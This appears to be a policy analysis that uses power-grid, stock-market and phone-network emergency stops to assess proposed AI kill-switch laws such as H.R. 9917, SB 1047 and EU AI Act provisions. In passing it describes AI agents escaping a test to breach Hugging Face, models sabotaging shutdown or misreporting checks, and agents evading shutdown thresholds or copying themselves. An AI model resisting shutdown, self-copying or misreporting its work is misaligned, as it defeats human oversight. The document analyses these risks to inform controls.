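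Unnecessary trips are still the most common error. *NERC MISOPS*, an Oak Ridge National Laboratory study for the US Department of Energy, found that they were by far the largest category of protection errors that power companies reported. WECC's *Indicator Dashboard Report Q4 2025*, which covers the grid in western North America, gives an error rate of 4.3% for protection equipment in that quarter. Six of the errors were failures to trip, or slow trips, during a real fault. WECC considers these more severe because the fault stays on the system until more distant equipment clears it.

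On an ordinary day, engineers who think a missed fault is worse than a false trip would be right to accept that balance, because neighbouring lines can take over from one that disconnects needlessly. In 2003 the neighbouring lines were already fully loaded, so the overload that made a false trip more likely also made it more harmful. An estimate of disruption based on ordinary days would therefore be far too low for the days when false trips are most likely to happen together.

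Reconnecting can also be dangerous. Relays often reconnect a line within half a second, because most faults are temporary. During the 2003 cascade, relays reconnected a line in Michigan this way while the grids at its two ends were badly out of step. The investigators found no evidence that this damaged nearby generators, but suggested studying whether the line needed a device to block reconnection until the two ends were in step.

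### Spain and Portugal, April 2025

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all their power. Specialists from two grid operators unaffected by the blackout led a 49-member expert panel to investigate it. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, presented the panel's findings in *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), which describes the first European blackout in which voltage rose too high.

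The final sequence took 24 seconds, starting at 12:32:57, when generators supplying 355 MW near Granada disconnected. Another 727 MW disconnected in Badajoz at 12:33:16, and 928 MW across five provinces a second later. The generators had been absorbing reactive power, a component of alternating-current power that raises voltage when there is too much of it. Each disconnection pushed the voltage up and so helped to cause the next. By 12:33:21 Spain had lost its alternating-current links to France and Morocco.

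Some of this equipment should have stayed connected. The panel found that many protection settings differed from the applicable requirements or did not suit the grid's needs. The first loss, near Granada, began when overvoltage protection disconnected a transformer, according to the trade publication Power Magazine. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* puts the voltage on the transformer's main-grid side at that moment at 417.9 kilovolts, below Spain's upper limit of 435.

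The panel also blamed factors other than the settings. Spain allowed voltages close to the level at which generators disconnect. Many wind and solar plants could not adjust their reactive power in response to voltage, and some conventional plants provided less control than the rules required. Operators had shunt reactors, which lower voltage, but had to switch them by hand. At 12:32 about 58% of the shunt reactor capacity was connected, and operators had no time to add the rest.

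Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, had already asked for a review of overvoltage settings to prevent more incorrect disconnections. It had an interest in drawing attention to other companies' equipment, because its own voltage control was in question. The panel's findings support the operator's complaint about the settings, but they also show that the grid was poorly able to withstand even a few incorrect disconnections.

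Restoring power took much longer than losing it. Power Peak Digest reports that operators had fully restored the Portuguese transmission grid by 00:22 the next morning and the Spanish one by 04:00. Some of their first attempts to start power stations without outside electricity failed.

### Cutting off some customers to save the rest

Electricity supply and demand have to match from moment to moment. If demand exceeds supply, the frequency of the current drops, and if it drops too far, generators disconnect to avoid damage. Automatic load shedding cuts off blocks of customers before that happens. When the U.S.-Canada task force reported in 2004, American rules called for systems that could shed at least 25–30% of demand in each region. These systems generally started when the frequency fell from its normal 60 hertz to 59.3, and cut off more customers at each further step. Load shedding triggered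 by low voltage in one area was optional.

Cleveland and Akron did not have the optional kind. The investigators estimated that shedding 1,500 MW there, about a fortieth of the demand in the area the blackout eventually hit, might have prevented the whole blackout if it had been done before Sammis-Star failed at 16:05. Less than five minutes after the failure, at 16:10, the frequency-based system cut off about 1,750 MW around Cleveland, but by then that was not enough to stop the frequency falling even there.

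Load shedding has succeeded when the isolated area still had enough generation. It helped keep the power on in most of New England in 2003. In July 2021, Spain and Portugal separated from the rest of the European grid for about an hour. Some customers lost power, but there was no major damage to the power system, according to the *Final report on the power system separation of Iberia from Continental Europe* (2022) by ACER, the EU's agency of energy regulators.

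In 2025, load shedding started in both Spain and Portugal but could not stop a blackout caused by excessive voltage. Cutting off customers reduces demand, but it also lightens the load on power lines, which tends to raise the voltage further. Red Eléctrica says that load shedding on its transmission grid worked correctly, which may well be true, since it was designed for a shortage of power. The expert panel wants grid operators to update their defence plans to handle fast voltage changes as well.

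Load shedding did not prevent two other, simpler failures. ENTSO-E's *4 July 2025 grid incident in the Czech Republic* (2026) describes an area that became isolated with such a large gap between generation and demand that it collapsed immediately, despite load shedding. In the 2003 blackout, each owner had set its generators to protect its own equipment, but nobody had coordinated those settings with load shedding. Many generators therefore disconnected too early for load shedding to work well, which left the grid with too little power.

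### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Stock markets have emergency stops for single firms as well as for the whole market. On 1 August 2012 the American broker Knight Capital lost control of SMARS, the software that sent its orders to exchanges. A technician had installed new code on seven of the software's eight servers but not the eighth, which still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the setting that had once switched this function on. When customers' orders reached the eighth server, the old function kept sending orders without counting the shares already traded.

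The US stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), described the results in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). In about 45 minutes, SMARS turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. By the time SMARS stopped, Knight had bought about $3.5bn of shares it did not want and sold about $3.15bn of others that it would have to buy back. Knight eventually lost more than $460m, or roughly $10m for each minute of trading.

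Knight's system sent staff 97 automatic emails about the error before the market opened, but its designers had not intended them as alerts and nobody acted on them. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2m limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could stop orders. The main risk monitor relied on people to watch it, did not display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy.

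Knight also had no procedure telling its engineers when to disconnect a faulty system. They looked for the cause while SMARS kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated the old function on those servers too. Disconnecting SMARS entirely would have stopped a legitimate service that handled at least 1% of trading in US-listed shares, but engineers could have done it without knowing which server was at fault. The narrower repair depended on a correct diagnosis, and Knight's was wrong. When nobody understands a fault and losses are growing by the minute, a wider stop can be the more cautious choice.

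An SEC rule against this kind of accident was already in force. Rule 15c3-5, adopted in 2010, requires brokers to have controls that block duplicate or otherwise erroneous orders and keep total trading within preset limits. The chief executive must certify these controls every year. Knight had checks on orders before they reached SMARS, but hardly any on the orders SMARS sent out. In its reviews, Knight had confirmed that the existing checks worked but had not considered what would happen if SMARS itself malfunctioned. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

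### Halting a whole market

A market-wide halt stops everyone from trading, including those who have done nothing wrong. US regulators introduced such halts after the crash of October 1987. In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, the S&P 500 fell 7%, the first threshold for a halt, on the 9th, 12th, 16th and 18th, and trading stopped for 15 minutes each time. A halt gives traders time to take in the news, find money and correct their orders, but it can't make shares worth more. On the 16th, trading halted almost as soon as the market opened, and the index still ended the day 12% lower.

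In 2021, a working group of exchanges and other market participants reviewed the four trading halts of March 2020 and concluded that they had calmed trading without causing harm. Many of its members ran the system they were judging, and nobody can know what would have happened without the halts. Still, the market reopened on schedule each time and never reached the second threshold, a 13% fall.

China's experience was much worse. From January 2016, a 5% move in the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed the market for the day. On 4 January, the first trading day under the rule, the index fell 5%, then reached the 7% limit within minutes of trading resuming. On 7 January it fell through both thresholds within half an hour of the market opening. The regulator suspended the rule that evening.

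Many people blamed a "magnet effect", in which traders who expect a halt rush to sell before it locks them in, and so bring it about. In 2024 Hui Chen and colleagues published a model of this effect in the *Journal of Finance*. Traders in the model know they cannot adjust their holdings during a halt, which makes prices more volatile and a halt more likely as prices approach the threshold. The model shows that the effect is possible, but not how much of China's fall it caused. Bad economic news and a weakening currency were also pushing shares down that week.

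The distance between the thresholds probably mattered. China left only two percentage points between a short pause and closing for the day, so anyone who still wanted to sell after the first halt had good reason to hurry. In the United States, the second threshold is six points beyond the first and triggers only another short pause.

### Switching off mobile phones

On 11 August 2011, BART, the rail operator in the San Francisco Bay Area, expected a protest over a fatal shooting by its police. It cut the power to its own wireless equipment in several downtown San Francisco stations for about three hours to stop protesters from coordinating by phone. No large protest took place that day, but nobody can tell whether the cut prevented one. The following Monday, demonstrators angry about the cut disrupted the same stations.

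The stop covered a small area but affected every phone in it. Passengers could not call 911 on their mobiles. BART pointed out that they could still use the train intercoms or speak to its staff. This could help someone who fell ill near a working intercom, but not a relative elsewhere trying to reach a passenger. A phone can often make an emergency call through another network when its own fails, but this does not work underground if the networks share the equipment that has lost power.

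In December 2011 BART adopted a policy that limits such cuts to extraordinary circumstances, such as strong evidence of imminent unlawful activity that threatens passengers' safety. The cuts themselves are still no more selective, because the equipment can't separate a protester's phone from a patient's.

The United States also has a national protocol, Standard Operating Procedure 303, for shutting down mobile service in an emergency. It followed the London bombings of July 2005, after which officials cut mobile service in New York's road tunnels, fearing that someone might use a phone to set off a bomb. According to a summary published by the president's telecommunications advisory committee, state homeland security advisers, their deputies or the federal Department of Homeland Security decide on a shutdown, which can cover a single tunnel or a whole metropolitan area. A federal coordinating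 centre checks that the request is genuine, asks questions to establish whether the shutdown is necessary, and tells the phone companies. A similar process restores service.

The government has kept much of the protocol secret. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, sued for the full text, but a federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that the government could withhold material whose release might endanger people. Releasing the details might help bombers, but keeping them secret means that outsiders can't check whether the questions give proper weight to emergency calls, and hospitals and ambulance services can't prepare for the procedure.

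### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Grid engineers know where each line ends and which breakers isolate it. Their maps do have gaps. For example, the Iberian panel could only estimate how much small-scale solar power at Spanish homes and businesses had disconnected from the grid. AI is much less well mapped. A firm that buys accounting software may not know which model the software uses, let alone which data centre runs it.

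A short circuit also produces readings that engineers can reproduce in a test. No one has an equally clear measurement for an AI agent that is becoming dangerous, and relays made serious mistakes even when measuring two well-understood quantities. Protection equipment acts so often that WECC can calculate an error rate every quarter. Emergency AI shutdowns are too rare for that, so their designers will have to learn mostly from drills. Drills cannot show how a system would cope with a failure nobody has imagined, such as the one in which Iberia's load shedding failed.

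Opening a power line's breakers ends the short circuit on it, but an AI model that has been shut down can be restarted wherever someone holds a copy. Stock markets have a milder version of this problem. The same share trades on many exchanges, so halting trading on one would only move it to the others. US rules therefore halt trading on all of them at once. This works because regulators know every exchange and have authority over all of them. Nobody has a list of everyone who has downloaded an open-weight model.

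Traders anticipate trading halts, so markets are a better guide than power grids to how an AI system that can plan might respond to a shutdown rule. An agent that knew what would trigger a shutdown might keep its activity just below the threshold, or copy itself elsewhere as it approached the threshold. Keeping the trigger secret would make this harder, but it would also leave hospitals and other users less able to prepare.

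An AI shutdown could also affect the power grid directly, because AI data centres are among its largest customers. Utility Dive, citing the North American reliability body NERC, reports that a transmission fault in February 2025 led data centres in the eastern United States and Canada to cut their demand by 1.8 gigawatts. A government that ordered several large data centres to power off at once could cause a similar drop. It would need to warn the grid operator first, or agree on a slower shutdown sequence, to avoid causing a power emergency.

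## Legal texts: how draft laws define the reach of a shutdown

By early December 2026, neither the United States nor the United Kingdom had enacted a general power to shut down AI. Legislators in both countries had drafted such powers, but the drafts differ widely in what could be shut down, what evidence would be required, and how much they consider the effects on hospitals and power grids. The most detailed is the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, which Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced in July 2026.

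Lieu's office posted a draft dated 13 July. The US House of Representatives recorded the introduced bill, H.R. 9917, on 23 July under the same title and statement of purpose. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) lists thresholds, deadlines and penalties for the bill that also match the draft, so the draft is a good guide to the bill's wording.

### What companies would have to build

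The bill would work mainly through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security. Within 90 days of enactment, CISA would have to issue rules requiring covered companies to maintain the technical ability to stop inference, terminate users' access, suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use, and shut the system down.

Suspending one account or pattern of use is the narrowest of these stops. If criminals took over a few accounts, the company could cut off only those accounts. If they kept opening new accounts, it could block all requests like theirs from any account.

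The draft does not define "shut down". It lists stopping inference separately, so a shutdown presumably goes further, but that could mean halting training, powering off servers or withdrawing the copies that cloud companies resell. CISA would have to publish voluntary standards on how to shut a system down, but not until 180 days after enactment, three months after the first compulsory rules.

When it writes the rules, CISA would also have to consider requiring a graduated response for cases where there is evidence of a credible risk. The US House of Representatives draft lists these measures:

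- slowing the system, or reducing users' access or the computing power it receives
- disabling or restricting one of its capabilities
- suspending it
- shutting it down
- moving operations that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version

Moving dependent operations to a backup is the only measure on the list designed to protect people who rely on the system. CISA would have to consider these measures but could decide against requiring any of them. It would likewise have to consider the risk that a measure would disrupt critical infrastructure.

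The bill doesn't require companies to test the switch. It also excuses technical defects that a company corrects within 30 days of discovering them. Suppose a developer tries to stop a rogue agent and finds that its shutdown command doesn't reach half the servers. If the developer fixes the fault within 30 days, it may not have broken the law, even though the switch failed when it was needed. A similar grace period might be sensible for paperwork, but for the switch it removes much of the reason to find defects early.

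### The emergency order

Under a separate clause, if the Secretary of Homeland Security determines that a covered incident "has occurred", the Secretary may order the company to take action proportionate to the incident's nature and immediacy. The Secretary would first have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but not the departments responsible for energy or health. That omission matters less because the order would go through the director of CISA, whose agency coordinates the protection of critical infrastructure.

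The order may include any of the four required abilities. The clause doesn't mention the graduated measures, but its wording leaves room for them, so the Secretary could probably order a slowdown or a move to a backup. But a company can't switch its customers to a backup in an emergency unless somebody has already built and tested it. If CISA left the graduated measures out of its rules, the Secretary might in practice have to choose between suspending particular accounts or uses and cutting everybody off.

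As soon as practicable after receiving an order, a company would have to preserve the model weights and the system's operating records, tell operators and users about the order and how it might affect them, and confirm to the Secretary that it had complied. Keeping the weights lets investigators study what went wrong and lets the company restore the service, but stored weights can also be stolen.

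The company notifies users after the order is issued, and is required to do so only "to the extent practicable". A water utility might first learn of a shutdown when its software stopped responding. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) identifies continuity of service as a concern for businesses. Even an hour's warning would help a customer finish or cancel pending payments, although in some emergencies an hour would be too long to wait.

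The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the request would not suspend the order. The Secretary would then have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company would also have 60 days to ask a federal appeals court in Washington to review the order.

That rule makes sense because a developer that could delay an order just by objecting would probably object. But it also makes a mistaken order more damaging. If both sides used all the time they had, a mistaken shutdown would last a week before the Secretary's deadline passed. The draft sets no expiry date for an order and no procedure for lifting one in stages, so nothing obliges officials to reverse a broad shutdown quickly.

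Only the company could bring these appeals. A hospital that lost its software would have to persuade the company to appeal, and the company might have other priorities. Congress might not hear about the hospital either, because the Secretary's report would have to cover the reasons for the order, the actions ordered and the company involved, but not what the stop disrupted.

The penalties also encourage broad shutdowns. A company could be fined up to $2m for each day it broke the rules, and up to $20m for each day it defied an emergency order. For a company earning $500m a year from its models, the minimum for the bill to apply, the maximum fine for defying an order would be nearly 15 times its daily revenue from those models, which is about $1.4m. Because there is no penalty for stopping more than the order required, a company unsure what the Secretary meant by a proportionate response would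 have a strong reason to withdraw the whole model.

### Who and what the bill leaves out

The bill applies to AI systems whose training and development used more than $100m worth of computing, at US market rental prices. This excludes a small model trained specifically for hacking, however dangerous it is. Coverage also depends on when the computing is priced, which the draft doesn't specify. If developing a model took $120m of computing and prices later fell by a quarter, the same work would cost $90m, which is below the threshold.

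The company must also have earned at least $500m from such technology in the previous calendar year. A start-up that released a very capable model in January 2027 could not meet that test before January 2028, even if the model brought in billions in its first month. The threshold spares small firms the cost of compliance, but a model's danger doesn't depend on the previous year's revenue.

CISA could revise both definitions every year. It would have to consider what models can do and how developers release their weights, so it could eventually extend the definitions to cover a cheap but dangerous model. The thresholds are therefore less rigid than they look, but a yearly revision is too slow for an emergency.

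The bill covers more kinds of company than its publicity suggests. A company that runs a product built on a covered model can also qualify if it offers that technology to others and earns enough from it. That might include a cloud company that resells a developer's model, or a very large supplier of hospital software. Including them would help the government target its orders, because it could tell one supplier to disconnect one product. But each order binds only the company that receives it, so if a model were available from its developer and three cloud companies, stopping it everywhere would take four orders.

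The requirement that an incident "has occurred" would still let the Secretary act against a rogue AI system before it hurt anybody, because some incidents involve no harm. These include an AI system sabotaging a lawful shutdown instruction or hiding its actions from a monitoring system.

The requirement limits the government more when people are misusing a model that works as designed. Suppose CISA learns that a criminal group is about to use a model to attack water companies. One route to an order requires at least ten deaths or $100m in damage. The government could try to argue that the model is out of control because its developer never intended it to attack water companies, but the model would be doing what its user asked. The AI company would have to be able to suspend the group's accounts, and the Secretary could identify them as a risk, but the Secretary could not compel the suspension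 until an incident had happened.

One of the bill's supporters seems to think it goes further than it does. In the sponsors' announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), Brad Carson of the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation praises the bill for letting the government act when a deployed system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". Credible risk is the standard for the graduated measures that CISA might require of companies, not for the government's order.

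The bill probably does not address the problem behind the June 2026 suspension of Anthropic's models, despite the claim in the same announcement that it does. The Commerce Department used an export law in that case. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), the department acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around one model's safeguards. A weakness that researchers discover is probably not a covered incident, since it has caused no harm and may have come to light during structured testing, which the bill excludes. Officials who wanted to act on such a report would probably still need the export law.

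### Would the bill have covered the Hugging Face breach?

The sponsors' other example is the breach of July 2026, in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Their draft, which fits this case badly, was written before the breach became public. Virtualization & Cloud Review (2026) points out that the announcement cited the breach only later.

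OpenAI itself would almost certainly qualify, because it sells access to its models and earns far more than $500m a year. Its model's training cost is not public, but training a frontier model would very likely cost more than $100m.

It is also unclear whether the bill would cover one of the models involved, because that model was unreleased. Broadband Breakfast reads the bill as covering only systems that a company offers to others, but the draft's wording supports a wider reading. It defines a covered company partly by whether its systems are available to third parties, but defines a covered system only by the computing used to develop it. Once OpenAI qualified through its commercial models, the duty to be able to stop "a covered technology" could extend to models that it used only internally. A court might still prefer the narrower reading, because the drafters' announcement describes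 the bill's subject as "deployed" AI.

The testing exclusion is a more serious obstacle. A covered incident must occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. OpenAI said the breach occurred during an internal evaluation that prompted its models to attempt advanced hacking, so the company could argue that the whole episode was part of a test.

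The government could reasonably argue that the test ended when the agents escaped, because the draft defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment and the agents had left theirs by the time they reached Hugging Face. But the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the draft doesn't define or limit to controlled environments.

Even if the government won that argument, it would still need to show that a covered incident had happened. Without ten deaths or $100m in damage, it would most likely have to call the breach a loss of control, meaning that the system pursued a goal its developer or operator did not intend. OpenAI had told the agents to hack, but not to hack Hugging Face. Most people would call that a loss of control, but a company facing a shutdown order might say that the agents pursued the goal it intended and only chose a target it did not.

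The bill might have covered the breach, but only if the government won several disputes over its interpretation, probably while the agents were still active. A company also has 15 days to report an incident to the Secretary, which is far too long if the government is supposed to order an emergency stop.

Lawmakers could remove most of the doubt with a small change that ends the exclusion as soon as a test affects a computer whose owner has not agreed to take part. Developers could still provoke dangerous behaviour in their own laboratories without triggering an order, which is the purpose of the exclusion. Removing the exclusion altogether would be worse, because companies might then avoid the tests most likely to reveal a problem.

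### A low threshold for a drastic order

The same draft could also produce shutdowns that are much too broad, mainly because of how it defines a loss of control. The definition sets no minimum level of harm and includes an AI system "behaving contrary to the instruction" of its developer or operator in a setting related to critical infrastructure, or in another high-stakes setting. Suppose a hospital tells its scheduling assistant never to book two patients for the same slot, and the assistant does so anyway. A receptionist would correct the mistake in a minute, but on a literal reading it could count as a loss of control.

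The draft law sets no minimum for concealment either. AI models that write software sometimes report that they have run a check when they haven't. If a model hid this from a monitoring system, the company would have to report a covered incident, and the Secretary could issue an order. A company with hundreds of millions of users might have to file so many reports that CISA would struggle to find the dangerous ones.

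The phrase "loss-of-control scenario" also appears in S. 2938, a bill introduced in the U.S. Senate in September 2025 to set up a Department of Energy programme for evaluating advanced AI. A wide definition does less damage there, because evaluators who investigate harmless behaviour only lose some time. A power to order shutdowns needs a stricter definition, because the people who lose service may have nothing to do with the fault.

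A sensible Secretary would not withdraw a frontier model over a double booking, and the draft requires any action to be proportionate to the incident. In the expected-cost rule, the nature of the incident bears on the chance and size of the harm, but the draft does not mention D, the disruption the action would cause. The clause would therefore treat two equally grave incidents alike, even if one involved a model that writes advertising copy and the other a model that helps run ambulance dispatch.

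Under the bill, an order is more likely when a system works in critical infrastructure, because a disobedient system there counts as out of control. The order clause does not require extra care in these cases. The only instruction to consider infrastructure applies to the rulemaking, which happens months or years before anyone knows which model has failed or who depends on it.

If the law doesn't require an agency to consider the harm a shutdown could cause, a court might. American judges generally expect an agency to consider the important aspects of a problem before it acts, and the collapse of a hospital service would surely be one of them. But the court would review the order after it had taken effect. It would be safer to put the duty in the clause on shutdown orders, and California's legislature has already written a suitable sentence.

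### California's full shutdown, and a button for companies

SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of frontier models, passed the state legislature in 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100m to train and used more than 10^26 computing operations. Before training one, a developer would have needed to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly, which the bill defined as stopping the model's training and every copy and modified version under the developer's control. The definition therefore included training and excluded copies that other people had downloaded and ran themselves, two points that H.R. 9917 leaves open.

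The developer would also have had to consider, "as appropriate", the risk that a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. This duty applied when the developer was shutting the model down, which is when someone can find out whether a hospital or a power company is using it. It was still a weak safeguard, because a developer could consider the risk and go ahead without warning anyone, and "as appropriate" left it a good deal of discretion. The required ability also covered only a full shutdown, with none of the milder steps in the federal bill.

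Cloud companies would also have had to be able to shut down the resources a customer was using to train or run models, if that customer used enough computing to train a covered model. Other customers in the same data centre could have stayed online. H.R. 9917 does not require this as directly, although the ability to isolate one customer could prevent some overly broad stops.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. Both criticisms apply to the cost threshold in H.R. 9917. Congress would have to defend it as the California bill's supporters defended theirs, by arguing that cost is easier to measure than danger.

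Two years later, in an order of September 2026, Newsom asked for expert advice on emergency shutoffs but gave nobody the power to stop an AI system. He leaves office in January 2027, so his successor will probably decide what to do with the advice. Congress may also limit what California can do. As introduced, a House bill called the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in areas such as audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast. One of its two sponsors has since proposed keeping state laws that protect people better than the federal rules do.

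US Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, has proposed that companies rather than officials control the kill switch. His AI Emergency Button Act would require anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States to give it one, according to his summary, quoted in The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). On 16 September he asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which a single objection can block.

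Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected, asking whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions and warning that an open-ended requirement could affect search engines too. He wanted a bipartisan committee to study the dangers first, but Kennedy rejected this as another delay. According to The New York Sun's *Rand Paul Spikes Kennedy’s Bill To Mandate AI ‘Kill Switches’*, Kennedy admits that his bill is imperfect but thinks it necessary.

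Paul objects to who would have to install a switch, and he has a point there, because a vague definition of "advanced" would impose costs on firms whose software endangers nobody. But more switches wouldn't necessarily mean broader shutdowns. If the prescription software had its own switch, someone could stop it without stopping the underlying model, and the pharmacy next door could keep using that model for something else.

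Leaving the decision to companies is also risky, because a developer that would bear little of the damage from a rogue system has reason to wait too long before shutting it down. Developers know their systems better than any official does, which is a good reason to let them act first but not to deny everyone else the power to act.

A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders goes much further than either. According to his office, the Artificial Superintelligence Ban Act would prohibit AI that surpasses human intelligence, as well as systems with dangerous abilities such as subverting shutdown commands. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator is operating. Some frontier models have already sabotaged shutdown mechanisms in artificial tests. Depending on how the regulator interpreted "abilities", the ban could therefore require a very broad shutdown without an emergency,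 including of models that businesses use today.

Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported that senators expected none of these bills to move soon. H.R. 9917 has somewhat better prospects. By 19 October, twelve other members of the US House had cosponsored it, two of them Republicans. In late November the bill was still in the Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended on 3 January 2027. If Congress doesn't, he will have to reintroduce it, but by then his party will control the House and he will be its fourth-ranking Democrat.

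The law firm Crowell & Moring lists mandatory kill switches among the ideas with bipartisan support, but expects divided government to make the timing of any law uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). Lau, Frame and colleagues also found it unclear what form AI legislation would take after the Democrats won both chambers in November (*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

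### Britain and the limits of a national order

In Britain, Alex Sobel's amendment covers data centres and the AI systems inside them. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, has proposed another that also extends to whole data centres. Neither had become law by early December 2026.

The one real advantage of a power over buildings is that ministers can find a building without knowing which company trained the model or how much it cost. They could therefore shut down a dangerous system that fell below every American threshold. But the shutdown would also affect the building's other tenants, unless ministers used Sobel's option of closing only the AI system and the data centre's operator could isolate it.

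The government replied that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off". The best argument for this is that many of the models British organisations use run on servers in other countries, where ministers have no power to shut them down. An order to close a British data centre could therefore leave those models running, while also stopping services in Britain that did not need to stop.

But this argument doesn't apply to every shutdown. Some dangerous systems would run only in Britain, and shutting down the British part of a larger system might still allow more time to respond or protect a particular target. Ministers could also order British networks to block traffic to a foreign service, although anyone with a private connection abroad might get round the block. The argument shows that a British switch could not deal with a worldwide emergency by itself, but few supporters of the switch would need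 to claim that it could.

Several of the leading developers, by contrast, are American companies, and an order to one of them under H.R. 9917 could stop its model for customers everywhere. The draft requires notice to every user, without limiting this to Americans, but foreign governments would have no say in the decision and foreign hospitals could not appeal. Britain might therefore be unable to stop a dangerous American model or to keep a useful one running.

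### The European Union's stop button

The European Union has already enacted a stop requirement, but it applies to a much smaller unit, the individual AI system. Article 14 of its AI Act requires companies that make "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them. The person overseeing a system must be able to halt it "in a safe state" with a stop button or something similar.

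None of the American or British texts has an equivalent of those last words. The developer has to decide in advance what the system should do when it stops, which might be to leave a valve where it is or return control to a person. The organisation using the system then decides when to stop it, and usually knows better than a minister what depends on it.

The list of high-risk uses includes AI that serves as a safety component in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity, in managing road traffic, or in running critical digital infrastructure. An AI system that controlled a water company's chlorine doses would very likely need a safe stop. An agent that paid the company's invoices probably would not, even though the company might struggle to operate if payments stopped for a month. Article 14 would also do little about an agent that had escaped onto other people's computers, because its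 stop button stops only the system the overseer controls.

These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. According to "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (National Law Review, July 2026), they will now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including infrastructure, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as machinery and medical devices.

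Article 93, in a different part of the Act, covers the general-purpose models that other AI systems are built on. It lets the European Commission ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall such a model, and the Commission can fine a developer that refuses. None of the other texts comes closer to an enacted shutdown power. The drafters wrote the article to enforce rules on the European market rather than to halt an attack in progress, and it contains no duty to protect infrastructure that relies on the model. Like a British order, a request under Article 93 could also leave the model running in the rest of the world.

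| Text | Unit stopped | Trigger | Who decides | Infrastructure safeguard | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (US) | An account, a pattern of use or a model | A covered incident "has occurred" | Secretary of Homeland Security | CISA considers infrastructure when writing rules, but the order clause doesn't mention it | In a House committee |
| AI Emergency Button Act (US) | An advanced model | The company judges that it has lost control | The company | Kennedy described none | Blocked in the Senate in September |
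| SB 1047 (California) | A model's training and every copy the developer controls | Conditions in the developer's own safety plan | The developer | Developer considers disruption when shutting down | Vetoed in 2024 |
| Sobel and Clement-Jones amendments (UK) | A data centre or, in Sobel's, an AI system inside it | An emergency | Ministers | Ministers could choose Sobel's narrower option | Not enacted |
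| EU AI Act, Article 14 | One high-risk AI system | The overseer's judgement | The organisation using it | The system must halt in a safe state | Enacted, but applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | A general-purpose model on the EU market | The Commission finds action necessary and appropriate | European Commission | None specific to infrastructure | Enacted |

### A switch for attackers

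Any mechanism that lets a company shut down its model for everyone is also a target for attackers. Someone who stole the right credentials could cut off every customer at once. The shutdown might be the attacker's whole aim, or a way to disable security software that relies on the model before breaking into another system.

The objection is somewhat weaker because the target already exists. Developers can already withdraw their own models, as Anthropic did in June 2026. Under H.R. 9917, the Secretary would send an order and the company's staff, rather than the government, would carry it out, which gives them a chance to notice if something is wrong.

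Companies would need a way to tell a real shutdown order from a forged one. Under the US protocol for shutting down mobile networks, a federal centre checks each request before the phone companies act. The draft of H.R. 9917 requires the company to confirm afterwards that it has obeyed, but gives it no procedure for confirming beforehand that the order is genuine. With fines of up to $20m a day for disobedience, an employee who received a convincing fake might be afraid to question it. CISA could fix this with a verified channel for orders and a requirement that two people approve any shutdown above a certain size.

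An attacker might not need to steal or forge anything to trigger a shutdown. The bill's definition of loss of control does not require harm, so someone could trick an AI agent into misbehaving in front of its monitors and hope the government overreacts. Requiring a minimum level of harm, or of credible danger, would make this harder and would also reduce accidental false alarms.

The supporters' main reply is that having no reliable switch would be worse. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI argues in the sponsors' announcement that no law guarantees that developers can shut down a system that has escaped human control. This is a good reason to require a switch, but the switch would still need to be secured, and the bill's text contains almost nothing about who may use it or how a company should protect it.

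### Foreign customers

Foreign buyers might also hesitate to rely on a model that the US government can turn off. A German hospital group could decide that an American model's slight advantage over a European one isn't worth the risk of losing access because of a decision in Washington. If enough customers did the same, American developers would lose sales, and an overly broad shutdown power might then reach too few of the models in use worldwide to serve its purpose.

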